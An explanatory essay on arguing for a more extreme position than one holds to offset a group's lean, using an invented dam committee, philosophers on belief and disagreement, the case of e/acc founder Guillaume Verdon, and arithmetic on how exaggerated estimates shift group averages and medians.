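# Taking a position to balance a debate, and what it does to group reasoning

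## What it means to argue as a counterweight

Counterweighting means arguing for a position more extreme than one's own to offset what others in a debate are saying. Someone who thinks a committee is too alarmed describes the danger as smaller than they believe it is, and someone who thinks the committee is too relaxed describes it as larger. People usually measure the gap between the stated and private positions in credence, which is how probable a person thinks a claim is, expressed as a number from 0 to 1 or as a percentage. A person with a credence of 0.1, or 10%, that it will rain tomorrow thinks rain is possible but unlikely.

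Arguing as a counterweight resembles some established practices. Barristers argue for whoever hires them, debating societies assign sides by lot, and for centuries the Catholic Church had an official whose job was to argue against each candidate for sainthood (the origin of the phrase "devil's advocate"). Everyone in those settings knows that the speaker is filling a role, but people who argue as a counterweight usually choose the role themselves and often tell no one. They expect a one-sided discussion to end up more balanced if someone argues for the other side. Whether it does depends partly on arithmetic and partly on how people behave in groups.

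### An example, and four things it is not

Ten people on a town committee have to judge the chance that an old dam will fail within fifty years. Nine of them say about 50%. The tenth, Ruth, thinks 10%. She expects that if she says so, the others will come down only a little, perhaps to 40%, and the town will spend money it needs elsewhere. So she argues as if the chance were 1%, and doesn't mention the cracked spillway, which does worry her. Her motive may be good, since she wants the committee to end up near 10%. If the committee then averages everyone's figures and she submits 1%, she is engaging in strategic exaggeration, which means reporting a more extreme figure than one believes in order to move the group's pooled figure.

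Suppose an eleventh member, Amos, believes the risk is 1% and says so. This is authentic dissent, disagreement from someone who holds the dissenting view. His speech might match Ruth's word for word, but different things would change their figures. Amos would give up 1% if the reasons that led him to it turned out to be wrong. Ruth chose her figure in response to the others' estimates, so if they had said 20%, she might have argued for 5%.

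Labelled devil's advocacy is different again, because everyone knows that the chair has asked Ruth to argue that the dam is safe, whatever she thinks. Her listeners don't learn from her speech how likely she thinks it is that the dam is safe, and they don't suppose they have. Psychologists have tested whether appointed critics help a group as much as sincere ones do.

Ruth could also tell the committee that it has heard plenty about the cracks, so she will spend her five minutes on the new drainage works. This is selective emphasis. She chooses the true points the committee has heard least about. She believes everything she says, and if someone asks for her estimate, she answers 10%.

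If Ruth says "I put it at 1%", she is lying, because she is telling the others something false about her own view and wants them to believe it. If she only lists reassuring facts and lets them infer 1%, she misleads them on purpose without saying anything false. A person can therefore argue as a counterweight with or without lying, and whether the listeners are deceived depends largely on what they think the speaker is doing.

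### Two probabilities in one head

Ruth's 10% combines her own judgment with other people's. Suppose her own reading of the inspection records brought her to 4%. She then learned that nine sensible neighbours thought 50%, allowed for most of them having got that figure from the same newspaper story, and moved up to 10%. The 4% is what her own reasoning suggests, and the 10% is her all-things-considered view, meaning her credence after taking account of what other informed people think.

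The philosopher Zach Barnett has written two papers about this gap. In the later one, *Six Roles for Inclination* (2024), he gives the example of a student who works a problem and gets 3, but the answer key says 4. The student checks the work twice, still gets 3, cannot find a mistake, and concludes that the answer is probably 4. The student now believes 4 but remains, in Barnett's term, "inclined" toward 3. A person can be in both states at once without being irrational, provided they do not confuse the two when talking to somebody else.

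Confusing them makes listeners count the same evidence twice. Barnett gives the example of a patient who sees two equally competent doctors. They reach opposite diagnoses and then compare notes. The humble one becomes agnostic, while the other does not budge. The patient, hearing one agnostic and one confident doctor, sides with the confident one. But the two examinations pointed in opposite directions with equal force, so the patient ought to be undecided. Suppose that after the examinations the humble doctor gives a diagnosis 80% and the stubborn doctor gives it 20%. After they compare notes, the humble doctor moves to 50% and the stubborn one stays at 20%. A patient who averages their current opinions gets 35%, while the average of their independent judgements was 50%. The stubborn doctor's examination gets three quarters of the weight because it counts once directly and again through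 the humble doctor's revised opinion.

Barnett's remedy is for people to combine their own assessments, not the beliefs they hold after taking others' views into account. A doctor giving a second opinion, for example, may do better to report what the examination alone suggests, and a patient who has told that doctor about the first opinion may do well to ask for this. Barnett adds that a simple average of these assessments is still not enough, because some judges are more reliable than others and some share sources.

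Counterweighting produces a version of the same fault. Ruth's 1% also depends on her neighbours' opinion, because she lowers her figure as theirs rise. Someone who averages all ten figures counts the neighbours' view nine times, then subtracts an unknown amount of it through Ruth's figure. If two or three members adjust their figures this way without saying so, nobody can work out what the ten of them found in the inspection records. Ruth could prevent this by giving two figures, "4% on my own reading, 10% once I allow for all of you", though she would lose any extra influence the 1% had.

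### Why people do it anyway

Defenders of the unpopular side usually cite the English philosopher John Stuart Mill, who gave several reasons in *On Liberty* (1859) for letting every opinion be heard. The opinion that people want to silence may be true. More often, it contains part of the truth that the accepted opinion leaves out. Even if it is wholly false, people who never have to answer it come to hold the true view as a prejudice, with little understanding of the reasons for it, and forget what it means.

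Mill went beyond the case for letting opponents speak, and came closer to counterweighting, when he discussed Rousseau, who praised the simple life in a century infatuated with its own civilisation. Mill thought the accepted opinions of the time were on the whole nearer the truth than Rousseau's, but that Rousseau's one-sided attack did good by breaking up a one-sided consensus. He concluded that as long as popular opinion is one-sided, it is better for the neglected truth to have one-sided champions too, because they are usually the most energetic.

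But Rousseau believed what he argued. Mill insisted that people must hear the opposing case from those who believe it and defend it in earnest, not just from their own teachers. He recommended inventing an opponent, and supplying the best arguments a skilful devil's advocate could think up, only where no real opponent exists. He also conceded that open debate often hardens partisans, and he expected calmer bystanders to be the ones who benefit. By Mill's reasoning, Ruth should be glad if Amos turns up, and she has little excuse for arguing his side for him when he is there.

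In *All Debates Are Bravery Debates*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2013; audio version, Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2019) observed that people who seem to disagree are often pushing different audiences away from opposite mistakes. A "bravery debate" is one in which each side sees itself as the brave minority. He begins with Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*, whose praise of selfishness had put him off because the world did not seem short of selfish people. Then he met a friend whose life the book had changed. The friend's family had taught him that any enjoyment was selfish and had shamed him into working for others at every moment. He needed the book's message as a correction, but it would have harmed a selfish reader.

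If that is right, one cannot judge a piece of advice without knowing which way its hearer already errs, and a speaker who knows which way the room errs has a reason to push the other way. But in *Should You Reverse Any Advice You Hear?*, published on his blog Slate Star Codex, Alexander pointed out that people choose whom to listen to. People who are already too selfish enjoy joining a movement that celebrates selfishness, while those who sacrifice too much join a charity group and encourage each other to sacrifice more. He thought this was more common than people finding the advice that would correct them, and described the result as two communities each growing more certain of its own position. He had the same worry about his own blog. He was 99% sure that the average person thinks too little about biological influences on society, but much less sure that this was true of his average reader.

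He suggested that people hearing advice check whether roughly as many people need the opposite advice, and whether they picked the source because they sympathise with it. If so, he thought they should give the opposite advice at least as much thought. He did not mean this as a universal rule, since nobody needs to hear more in favour of Russian roulette.

Self-selection considerably weakens the case for public counterweighting. Ruth has a captive audience of nine people who disagree with her. But if she writes a newsletter about how safe the dam is, her subscribers will mostly be people who already think it's safe. The 1% figure she gives to bring worried people down to 10% will instead move complacent people further from 10%.

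An argument about advice also doesn't automatically apply to facts. The right amount of selfishness to recommend may differ from one hearer to the next, but the chance that the dam fails is the same for everyone. If Ruth is right, every member of the committee should end at 10%, however far each has to move to get there. Telling them 1% helps only if they move only part of the way toward that figure.

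### Can one honestly argue for what one does not believe?

Philosophers have debated a related question about their own work. Equally able philosophers disagree about almost everything, and many of them accept that disagreement among equals should lower one's confidence. A philosopher who fully believes a contested theory therefore seems irrational, while one who defends it in print without believing it looks insincere. Barnett called this the Sincere Philosopher's Dilemma in *Philosophy Without Belief* (2019).

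His solution is for philosophers to follow the inclination described above and defend what seems right to them when they set aside their colleagues' opinions, whatever their all-things-considered credence. To show that this can help a group find the truth, he imagines a logic team of five who vote on a yes-or-no problem. One member, Vi, is right 90% of the time and the other four 75%, with independent errors. If everybody copies Vi, the team is right 90% of the time. If everybody votes for the answer they worked out alone, the majority is right about 93% of the time. So a member who sees that Vi disagrees, and rightly thinks Vi's answer is more likely to be correct, still has a reason to vote for their own.

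The margin is small and depends more on the group's policy than on any one vote. With exactly these figures, the team does no worse if one player copies Vi. If a second player does too, Vi's answer gets three of the five votes and the team's accuracy drops back to 90%. Barnett notes in the later paper that copying would be best if Vi were right 99% of the time and the others 60%, or if the others tended to make mistakes on the same problems as Vi.

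His other examples show when to act on one's own view and when to defer to the majority. Fifty doctors study an illness with two possible drugs. Forty-five favour drug X, and five, including Holly, favour drug Y. In past disputes of this kind, the larger group has been right nine times in ten. Holly should give her patients X, but she may still research Y, because the profession learns faster if a few people keep working on the less popular option. Similarly, an expert who privately likes a policy that most other experts think harmful should veto it if he is the governor, but argue for it if he sits on a committee weighing it. The committee can find the flaw in his reasons if he is wrong, but if he is right and keeps quiet, it loses the chance to correct itself.

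This strongly supports minority advocacy but offers Ruth little support. Barnett's committee member offers the considerations that actually incline him toward his view. On that model, Ruth may argue for 4%, the figure from her own reading, even though her settled credence is 10%. The model does not support her arguing for 1%, which does not seem right to her on any body of evidence. Barnett remarks that people asked to defend a conclusion their own thinking did not lead to may have little to say for it, and may feel that they are trying to trick the audience.

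In *Publishing without belief* (2019), Alexandra Plakias argued that there is nothing wrong with publishing philosophical work one does not believe, and that a rule against it would do harm. Authors who take disagreement seriously would have fewer papers they could honestly submit, while arrogant authors would carry on as before. She limits the claim to philosophical publishing and does not defend every author who lacks belief. In her reply to critics, *Publishing, Belief, and Self-Trust* (2022), she accepts, for instance, that hoaxers do wrong by passing off a performance as research.

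Sarıhan makes the main objection in *Problems with publishing philosophical claims we don't believe*. Authors who doubt their own thesis usually have a reason, and that reason usually bears on whether the thesis is true. An author who defends the thesis without disclosing the doubt is withholding evidence from the reader, as Ruth does by keeping quiet about the spillway.

Plakias answers that authors owe readers arguments, not a report of their own beliefs. A famous philosopher's belief is at best a sign that good evidence exists somewhere, and a paper should set out that evidence. This is why journals hide authors' names from reviewers. She says that a reviewer who recommends a paper and then learns that its author has just published the opposite view should be surprised but should not change the recommendation.

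The reply works where readers can check each step themselves, as they more or less can with a philosophical argument. It does little about the doubts the author left out, since readers can only check what is on the page, and it fails where listeners depend on the speaker's word. Plakias also points out a risk to the speaker. Experiments by Melnikoff and Strohminger (2020) support the old suspicion that people assigned to defend a view become more convinced of it and worse at seeing its flaws, so a counterweighter who starts out 10% confident in a view may grow more confident by defending it.

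Will Fleisher tries to draw the line between the two kinds of setting. He defends endorsement, a provisional commitment to a theory for the purposes of inquiry. Endorsers assert the theory, defend it, and build their research on it. They may rationally do this while thinking the theory is probably false, so long as they do not know it to be false. Fleisher explains in *A Defense of Endorsement* that some reasons for working on an idea are not evidence that it is true. For example, the idea may be easy to test, or a field may be settling too early and need somebody to disagree. The second reason is very nearly the counterweighter's, and Fleisher considers it legitimate.

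Critics call this insincere, because an assertion normally presents the speaker as believing it. Fleisher replies that sincerity means not intending to deceive, and that what counts as deception depends on what the audience expects. He distinguishes advocacy assertions, which answer a field's contested questions and are expected to provoke argument, from evidential assertions, such as reports of experimental results, which the audience will believe on the speaker's word. Speakers need only endorse their advocacy assertions, but they typically must believe their evidential ones. He grants that audiences can mistake one kind for the other, particularly when conference remarks reach outsiders, and he wants the profession to manage its settings more carefully.

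Fleisher also limits this permission to inquiry. In betting, engineering or public policy advice, he says, people should go by their credences. Ruth's committee is doing both engineering and policy, and the others will take her 1% figure on trust. By his standards, she may argue the neglected side in a seminar on dams, where people understand that speakers may defend positions they don't believe, but she may not give the town a number she doesn't believe.

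### Four measures

These writers disagree partly because they look at different results, and a fair judgement of any real case has to consider all of those results.

One is the accuracy of the pooled view, meaning how close the group's average or joint judgement comes to the truth, in cases where people can find it out. Ruth is aiming at this, and Barnett calculates it for a logic team. Another is the range of arguments, meaning how many separate considerations and options the group finds. Mill cared most about this, and it is Holly's reason to keep studying the unpopular drug.

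It also matters how far apart the camps are in opinion and how much they dislike each other. Alexander's two communities, each growing surer of itself, might together have found every argument and still have lost the ability to use the other side's. The remaining measure is whether listeners can tell what speakers believe. One could test this on the dam committee by asking each member after the meeting to write down what Ruth really thinks, and checking whether anyone writes 10%.

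A speech can do well by one of these measures and badly by another. Ruth's 1% might bring the committee's average closer to the truth while misleading the other nine about what the member who read the records thinks. If a new survey next year changes her estimate to 40% and she says so plainly, the others won't be able to tell whether that is her real estimate.

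## Effective accelerationism, founded to balance the AI safety movement

The founder of effective accelerationism, a real movement, has described doing much the same thing as the invented Ruth. Supporters of the movement, usually called e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), want artificial intelligence and other technologies to advance as fast as possible. It arose in opposition to AI safety, the field that tries to prevent advanced AI from causing serious harm, including human extinction. It also opposed effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose members often rank AI among the greatest dangers. The name is a jab at EA. People in e/acc call those who urge caution "doomers" or "decels", short for decelerationists.

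Guillaume Verdon announced e/acc in May 2022 from an anonymous Twitter account named Beff Jezos. He was a Canadian physicist who worked on quantum computing at Google's parent company and was about to found a chip company, Extropic. During the pandemic he had started talking late at night in Twitter's live audio rooms, where he met another anonymous user, bayeslord, who became e/acc's co-founder. In a later session, which appears in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Verdon recalled that the group had bonded over mocking effective altruists and AI safety. Forbes identified him in December 2023, partly by comparing recordings of his voice, and soon afterwards he explained himself at length on Lex Fridman's podcast.

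### What Verdon said he was doing

Nearly two hours into the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, Verdon said that one narrative had been taking over Silicon Valley, and that a movement on the opposite side was important for shifting the range of opinions. He compared this with the balance between central control and decentralization, where he thought the best point always lies "somewhere in the middle". Effective accelerationism pushes only for speed, novelty and disruption because he thought the balance was lacking.

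Fridman then asked whether jokes and memes lower the quality of debate. Verdon answered that social media rewards polarization and that e/acc was "literally trying to polarize the tech ecosystem" so that people could eventually have a conversation and find an optimum together. Asked how much AI safety mattered to him, he said he thought he would advocate for it if no one were working on it.

The remark about AI safety sounds like Ruth, whose figure moves when her neighbours' figures move. But it also fits the more ordinary view that a field deserves some people and money, already has plenty, and would do harm with more. Someone can hold that view sincerely, so the remark doesn't show that he overstated anything. The remark about polarizing is stronger evidence that he did, because a person who polarizes people in the hope that they will then meet in the middle has to take a more extreme position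 than the one he wants them to reach.

He was more explicit in 2026, in Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, an interview with the physicist Steve Hsu and two documentary makers. He said the platform's algorithm used to reward both violent agreement and violent disagreement, so opinion on any question ended up in two clusters at the extremes. His own opinions might lie somewhere between safety and unfettered acceleration, but he decided to take "the antipodal point to the current mode" (the position directly opposite the existing cluster) to create a second one. He called Beff an "instrumental character" and did not want people to connect Beff's manner with his own. A careful post took him a long time and few people read it, whereas he could write a hundred blunt ones in a day. He believed policy drifts toward wherever opinion clusters, and he wanted a second cluster "so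 that we don't over-regulate AI".

Verdon was counterweighting too, but where Ruth wants to shift an average, he wanted to add a second peak to the distribution of opinion, and he expected both peaks to influence policy. If he is right about how the platform worked, nobody would have read a moderate who posted a moderate view, and that is a better excuse for exaggerating than any Ruth has.

But he gave this explanation four years after the launch, when he had reason to remember the movement as planned. He also told Fridman that people had become pessimistic about the future around the end of 2021, and that he felt a responsibility to engineer a movement of "viral optimism". Elsewhere he said that talented engineers in big companies had come to hate themselves, and that he wanted an ideology in which they were the heroes. These motives are compatible with wanting to balance AI safety, but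 they are separate from it.

### What he and his co-founder believed

Two months after the launch, the founders published their doctrine in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022). It starts from the physicist Jeremy England's hypothesis that matter with a steady supply of outside energy tends to rearrange itself into forms that are better at capturing that energy and giving it off as heat. On this view, life is one such form, and evolution is a special case of the process. Intelligence is a faster version, since it lets an organism find resources by recognising patterns. The notes also describe companies and states as larger organisms competing for the same resources, and capitalism as a kind of intelligence because it sends resources to whichever of them prove useful.

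Their case against regulation rests on a theorem about natural selection by the statistician Ronald Fisher. In their version, a population's average fitness changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. They inferred that a society adapts faster when it permits more variety, and that rules suppressing variety slow it down. They added that planners at the top can't see enough of a complex system to steer it, and that corruption at the top spreads to everything below. The founders wanted to follow what they called the "will of the universe" toward civilizations that capture more and more energy, and they had no particular attachment to keeping intelligence in biological bodies. Verdon measures progress on the Kardashev scale, which grades civilizations by their energy use. A civilization at the first level uses as much energy as the Earth receives from sunlight.

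The founders didn't mention balance as an aim, and the argument doesn't depend on what effective altruists think or on whether the AI safety movement exists.

In a comment under *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a reader imagined a doctor who could treat a mother's cancer but declines, because her body's nitrogen and phosphorus will nourish younger living things and that is the will of the universe. The reader's point is that a tendency in nature isn't good just because it exists. The closest Verdon came to an answer was in the 2026 interview, where he said that pleasure and pain are only noisy signals of whether an organism will persist, so it is better to measure persistence directly. He thinks this makes e/acc's ethics objective, but it makes only the measurement objective and gives no reason to believe that persistence is what matters.

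Hsu suggested, in response to the argument from variance, that a worried person would happily accept as much variety as possible, provided the chance of a disaster for humanity stayed as low as possible. Verdon replied that you can't have both, since great inventions also come from rare, unpredictable events, and a society that suppresses rare events loses the inventions along with the disasters. Much of the dispute between e/acc and its moderate critics is about whether he is right. If people can tell in advance which technologies are likely to produce the disasters, they can slow those and leave the rest alone. Fisher's theorem doesn't settle the question, because it concerns populations that continue to reproduce, not ones that go extinct.

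Verdon's other lasting belief is that concentrated power over AI is dangerous. He told Fridman that safety is "the perfect cover" for centralizing power, because no amount of control can guarantee it and somebody can always ask for more. In 2026 he said that even a decent person who builds a single dominant AI creates a prize for less decent people. He therefore wants many competing systems, open-source software, and what he calls a Second Amendment for AI computing power. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) took its headline question from that last idea.

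He made versions of this argument in 2022, 2023 and 2026, while the politics around him changed a good deal. This suggests he believes it, because if he had adopted the position only to offset other people's, it should have shifted as theirs did. He also acted on his beliefs by leaving his job, selling his car, moving in with his parents and buying about $100,000 worth of processors to start his company. The company gives him a commercial interest in light regulation of AI, so a listener might reasonably discount what he says on that subject, but that interest doesn't mean he is insincere.

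### Optimism meant to come true

Verdon also has a reason for the way he talks that has little to do with balance or physics. He uses the word "hyperstition" for a belief that helps make itself true. He argues that people who expect a good future and think they can bring it about will build things, while people obsessed with catastrophe drift toward it. In 2026 he gave the example of an AI company that worries about hacking, trains a model on hacking for that reason, and so produces the dangerous model. He added that he would never have started Extropic without being a "slightly insane optimist".

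This is clearly right in some cases. Few founders would start a company if they dwelt on the failure rate, and a discouraged engineer may do better work after some encouragement. But the committee's confidence won't strengthen the dam in Ruth's town, and dams get repaired because people complain about the cracks. AI risk resembles both cases. Fear may have drawn talented people into building powerful systems, as Verdon says, but it has also led some of them to look for flaws.

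Anyone who accepts the idea of hyperstition has a reason to sound more hopeful than the evidence warrants, whatever other people are saying. So when Verdon, as Beff Jezos, announced that AI would make the future better, listeners could explain it in at least three ways. He might have believed it, he might have been trying to offset other people's pessimism, or he might have been saying it to make it happen.

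### What listeners made of it

Verdon told Fridman that much of the fun was meta-irony, which leaves the audience unsure whether the speaker is serious. His example was the movement's talk of thermodynamics as its god. He said the founders deliberately hid deep truths inside jokes, because it is hard to argue with a cartoon frog and keep one's dignity. This helped the movement grow, but it also meant that critics had to either take a post literally and look humourless or ignore it and leave the claim unchallenged.

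Many people concluded that e/acc wanted progress regardless of the consequences and didn't care whether AI killed everyone. Bayeslord said he never wanted to see another post claiming e/acc opposed work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. He called such "reliability engineering" valuable. On LessWrong, a forum popular with people worried about AI, a commenter under *based beff jezos and the accelerationists* complained of "smears" and pointed out that Beff himself had said a world with less consciousness would be worth less. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, not an ally of the AI safety movement, saw "fanaticism" and a god complex in e/acc. According to Reason, detractors called Beff's account "absolutely toxic for the AI discourse", while the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called him a patron saint of techno-optimism.

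Nobody seems to have tested whether followers can tell what Verdon believes. These reactions are anecdotes, and people who dislike a movement tend to misread it whatever its founder does. Still, bayeslord would have had no reason to protest if people had understood the message. Verdon disclosed his purpose nineteen months after the launch, almost two hours into a podcast, and most people who saw the posts will not have heard it.

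Verdon says he posted anonymously so that readers would judge his ideas without regard to his job or reputation, which recalls Plakias's point about anonymous review. That reason suits the founders' notes on thermodynamics, but he also wrote a hundred posts a day that were meant to spread, and those give readers little to check.

In 2023, the musician Grimes, who knows many people in the technology industry, warned the founders of a different problem. She told them, "You are freaking people out," and said they were causing people at non-profits to panic and push for regulation. If she was right, the founders' exaggeration was increasing support for both sides of the debate.

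### The case that it was overdue

Nadia Asparouhova's *Tech Strikes Back* (The New Atlantis, Winter 2024) gave the fullest sympathetic account of the movement. She found it odd that some of the people building AI were alarmed before it had done any demonstrable harm. In earlier technological revolutions, she wrote, the builders had championed the new technology, and regret came only after a boom and a crash. In March 2023 over a thousand people, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Two months later leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI.

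Asparouhova traced the mood to the public backlash against technology companies after the 2016 American election, which left many people in the industry ashamed of their work. She saw e/acc as a counterbalance to that shame as much as to AI safety, and described it as a cultural mirror with no real programme. She granted that its members could be juvenile, but stressed that in serious moments the founders did not advocate ignoring risks.

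The strongest reason to think the movement did some people good comes from Verdon, who says he regularly gets messages from former doomers who had been anxious and depressed, and who started a company after discovering a philosophy that gave them some agency. They resemble the friend in Scott Alexander's essay who needed to read *Atlas Shrugged*.

However, Verdon's case as a counterweight depends on which view was dominant, and Asparouhova's history conflicts with his account. Verdon recalls that when he arrived in the San Francisco Bay Area, by his dating around the start of 2023, fear of AI was the only ideology and "every AI lab was a doomer lab". Asparouhova describes AI safety before late 2022 as a niche subculture that the industry supported out of symbolic goodwill, much as a financier might support the arts. It became the public face of the debate only after ChatGPT's success, half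 a year after Verdon announced e/acc. The laboratories whose leaders signed the extinction statement were also building the systems.

Caution probably dominated conversation among AI researchers in Berkeley, where an optimist was the odd one out, but companies' spending already favored the accelerationists. Whether someone had a reason to push back against caution depended on whether they saw the danger in too much talk of doom or in too much haste. The same posts reached both the researchers and the companies.

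Other supporters also treated e/acc as a corrective, but not quite in the way Verdon did. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* is by a "radical libertarian at heart" who is more moderate in practice for pragmatic reasons and thinks the world needs "a strong dose" of libertarianism. The writer is judging what the audience lacks but sincerely holds the view being prescribed, so this is selective emphasis. Hsu took a different approach. He told Verdon that the documentary they were making had turned gloomy under the influence of his two colleagues, and that he was glad to have some positive energy in the room. He corrected the imbalance by inviting someone who disagreed, as Mill would have advised.

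### Buterin's middle position

In October 2023 Andreessen published a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that rejected fear of technology outright. The following month Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, responded with *My techno-optimism* (2023), which argued for a more selective optimism that he called d/acc. *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (Buterin, 2025) defines d/acc as decentralized, democratic and differentiated defensive acceleration. The core aim is to speed up the technologies that help people protect themselves, and to do so without giving control to a central authority.

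Verdon described d/acc to Fridman as a "fork" of e/acc, the programmer's term for a copy that is developed separately, and as an attempt at middle ground between e/acc and AI safety. It is a middle ground, but Buterin also changed the question from how fast to go to what to build first. He accepts Verdon's worry about concentrated power and the safety movement's worry about disaster, and bets that people can tell defensive technologies from offensive ones well enough to favour the defensive ones. Verdon denied this when he told Hsu that one can't remove the bad surprises and keep the good ones.

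If a debate does well when it finds more options, d/acc is the best thing to come out of this one. Verdon deserves a small part of the credit. Buterin's label plainly plays on his, Andreessen had taken up e/acc, and Verdon welcomes forks, saying that a movement that forbids them is a cult. But Buterin's essay was a response to Andreessen, who has been writing in praise of technology since at least 2011, before e/acc existed. Buterin also got comments on his draft from both sides. The people he thanked included Nate Soares and Jaan Tallinn, both prominent in AI safety, and Eli Dourado, an economist who writes in favour of faster technological progress. He needed people on both sides to consult, but he didn't need either side to exaggerate its views.

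Others took up the idea. Rob Wiblin interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism. He said he particularly liked the essay and told listeners about a startup programme called "def/acc".

In 2026 Verdon and Buterin debated in person in the a16z crypto show's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, which was something like the serious conversation Verdon had promised Fridman. They discussed whether anyone can steer acceleration, whether to slow AI down, and how open-source software and hardware could spread power. But the podcast belongs to Andreessen's investment firm, and a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026) shows that one of the two moderators, Eddy Lazzarin, also makes "The Case Against an AI Pause" on the firm's site. Verdon had said he was polarizing the industry so that the poles could talk, but this conversation was between one pole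 and the middle, because nobody there represented the people who want to stop AI development.

### What the movement can take credit for

Verdon thinks the plan worked. "We won, right? At least for now", he said in 2026. He meant that e/acc had created a second cluster of opinion, that policy had followed, and that the American administration was treating AI more or less fairly. He believes there would have been "pretty bad outcomes" without the movement.

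Part of this is easy to confirm. E/acc gave a name and a set of jokes to people who had lacked them, and some prominent people took it up. Asparouhova listed Andreessen and Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, among those drawn to the movement, some of whom put "e/acc" in their online names.

The claim about policy is much harder to support, because we can't observe what would have happened if Verdon had never posted as Beff Jezos. Investors and AI companies would have had reasons to resist regulation in any case, and an administration that dislikes regulation in general doesn't need e/acc's arguments from thermodynamics to oppose it for AI. Enthusiasm for technology was also reviving before e/acc. In 2019 the economist Tyler Cowen and the entrepreneur Patrick Collison called for a new science of progress, and a movement formed around the idea. Verdon's evidence fits the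 claim that he moved policy, but it fits equally well with his having given a slogan to people who were going to move it anyway.

Musk's career shows how hard it is to tell whether e/acc changed someone's position. He signed the letter calling for a pause in 2023, and by 2026 Verdon was delighted to hear "straight up e/acc gospel" in Musk's plans for satellites and computing in space. But Verdon had earlier told Fridman that Musk's aim was to stop OpenAI from cornering the market. That aim could have led Musk from asking rivals to pause to racing them, without any influence from e/acc.

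A contributor to *the slow death of the accelerationist*, a LessWrong discussion from spring 2026, described e/acc as politically shackled to MAGA, Donald Trump's movement, and asked whether it had ever been more than a demand for an unregulated technology sector, which it then got. The contributor did see some merit in Verdon's mixture of physics, economics and machine learning. Given the notes the founders wrote in 2022, the criticism is too strong as an account of what they believed, but it may be about right for what their followers wanted. People can adopt a slogan because they like what it leads to, without following the argument behind it or knowing that its author privately preferred a middle position.

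When Asparouhova reported an informal Twitter poll in which e/acc supporters split roughly evenly between left and right, Verdon, e/acc's founder, was saying that acceleration had replaced the old culture war. By 2026 he said that the dispute had become correlated with the usual political spectrum, with doomers leaning one way and accelerationists the other, and that he was aligned with the administration. He also said that the camps had sorted by place, with e/acc strong among founders in San Francisco and the safety movement strong in Berkeley. This looks a good deal like Alexander's two communities, though a self-selected poll and one man's impressions are weak evidence, and Verdon may not have caused any of the change.

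### Has he eased off?

Someone who takes a position to balance a debate should soften it as the other side weakens. Verdon thinks the balance has largely returned, so his behaviour in 2026 is a fair test of whether he wanted balance.

His position has shifted a little. He told Manifold that he used to favour pure decentralization and now thinks "a balance is important", perhaps with some light rules for AI that leave the details to companies. He described his method as thesis, antithesis and synthesis, and said the time for synthesis had come. He gave the interview at a conference in Berkeley, in what he called "the belly of the beast", because he said he wanted to talk with the people he had spent four years mocking and have them challenge him too.

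In the same interview, Verdon said that having no regulation is best for now, because nobody has proposed any of the right scope. He joked that he asks worried people whether they have an anxiety disorder, called their outlook a "mind virus", and compared those who exploit it for power to parasites. This is an awkward way to begin a synthesis, because it gives his followers a reason not to listen to the other side. He may talk this way out of habit, he may have kept up the character after it served its purpose, or he may believe more of what he says than the story about balance suggests. One of the documentary makers told him that somebody at the conference, on hearing of plans to interview an accelerationist, had objected to giving him a platform at all.

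## The arithmetic of pulling a group's view the other way

Nobody can measure Verdon's effect on policy, but we can calculate a speaker's effect on an invented group, then change who speaks and what they say.

### One person against four

Five people estimate a quantity whose true value is 50. Four of them say 40. This is a collective bias, which averaging doesn't remove because their errors are in the same direction. The fifth knows that the value is 50. If she says 50, the group's mean is 42, but if she says 90, the mean is correct.

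The 90 comes from a simple rule. If everyone else in a group of n people is off by b, a lone counterweighter has to overshoot the truth by (n − 1) × b, here 4 × 10 = 40. In larger groups the required figure soon becomes impossible. Ruth's committee has nine other members, all at 50%, and to bring the average down to her honest estimate of 10% she would have to report minus 350%. Reporting 1% brings it to 45.1%, while reporting 10% would have brought it to 46%. If the committee simply averages its figures, she misleads nine neighbours to move the result by less than one percentage point. Any larger effect has to come from persuading them.

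Saying 90 also works only if nobody else does the same. Suppose two of the five know that the value is 50, and each independently says 90. The mean is then 60, as far from the truth as when all five said 40. If three people do this, the mean is 70.

| People who know the value is 50 | Mean if they say 90 | Mean if they say 50 | Median if they say 90 | Median if they say 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
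| 1 | 50 | 42 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 60 | 44 | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | 70 | 46 | 90 | 50 |

If two people trying to offset a consensus knew about each other, each could say 65 and the group's mean would come out right. But people who do this in secret can't know how many others are doing the same, and the founder of a movement like e/acc can't control how many followers repeat the message.

The fifth speaker may also be wrong about the bias. If the other four say 50 and she says 90 because she expects them to lean low, the mean goes from 50 to 58. That makes it 8 points more accurate if the bias is real and 8 points less accurate if it isn't. Even when she is the only one doing this, she needs to be right about the group's lean more than half the time to improve accuracy on average. People sometimes have good evidence of such a lean, and researchers have tried using false figures to offset a known lean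 in groups of human estimators.

The median, the middle figure when all are put in order, responds differently to exaggeration. If one or two people say 90, it stays at 40, because the middle speaker still says 40. If a third joins them, it jumps to 90. Exaggeration therefore doesn't move the median until the exaggerators are a majority, and by then they don't need to exaggerate, because the median would be exactly right if all three said 50.

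### When everyone pulls

In that example, four people report honestly and don't respond to what the fifth does. Suppose instead that there are two speakers, and each wants the mean to equal their own belief. On a scale from 0 to 100, one believes the answer is 20 and the other 60. Both report honestly at first, and the mean is 40. The first speaker would have to say −20 to bring the mean down to 20, so she says 0, the lowest number allowed. The second would then have to say 120 to bring it up to 60, so he says 100, the highest. The mean is now 50, and neither can bring it closer to their own belief by changing their number.

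They would have reached 50 from any pair of beliefs with one below 50 and the other above it, because 50 is the average of the two ends of the scale. We can infer nothing else about their beliefs from that result. If the form had allowed figures up to 200, the same two people would have ended at 0 and 120, with a mean of 60.

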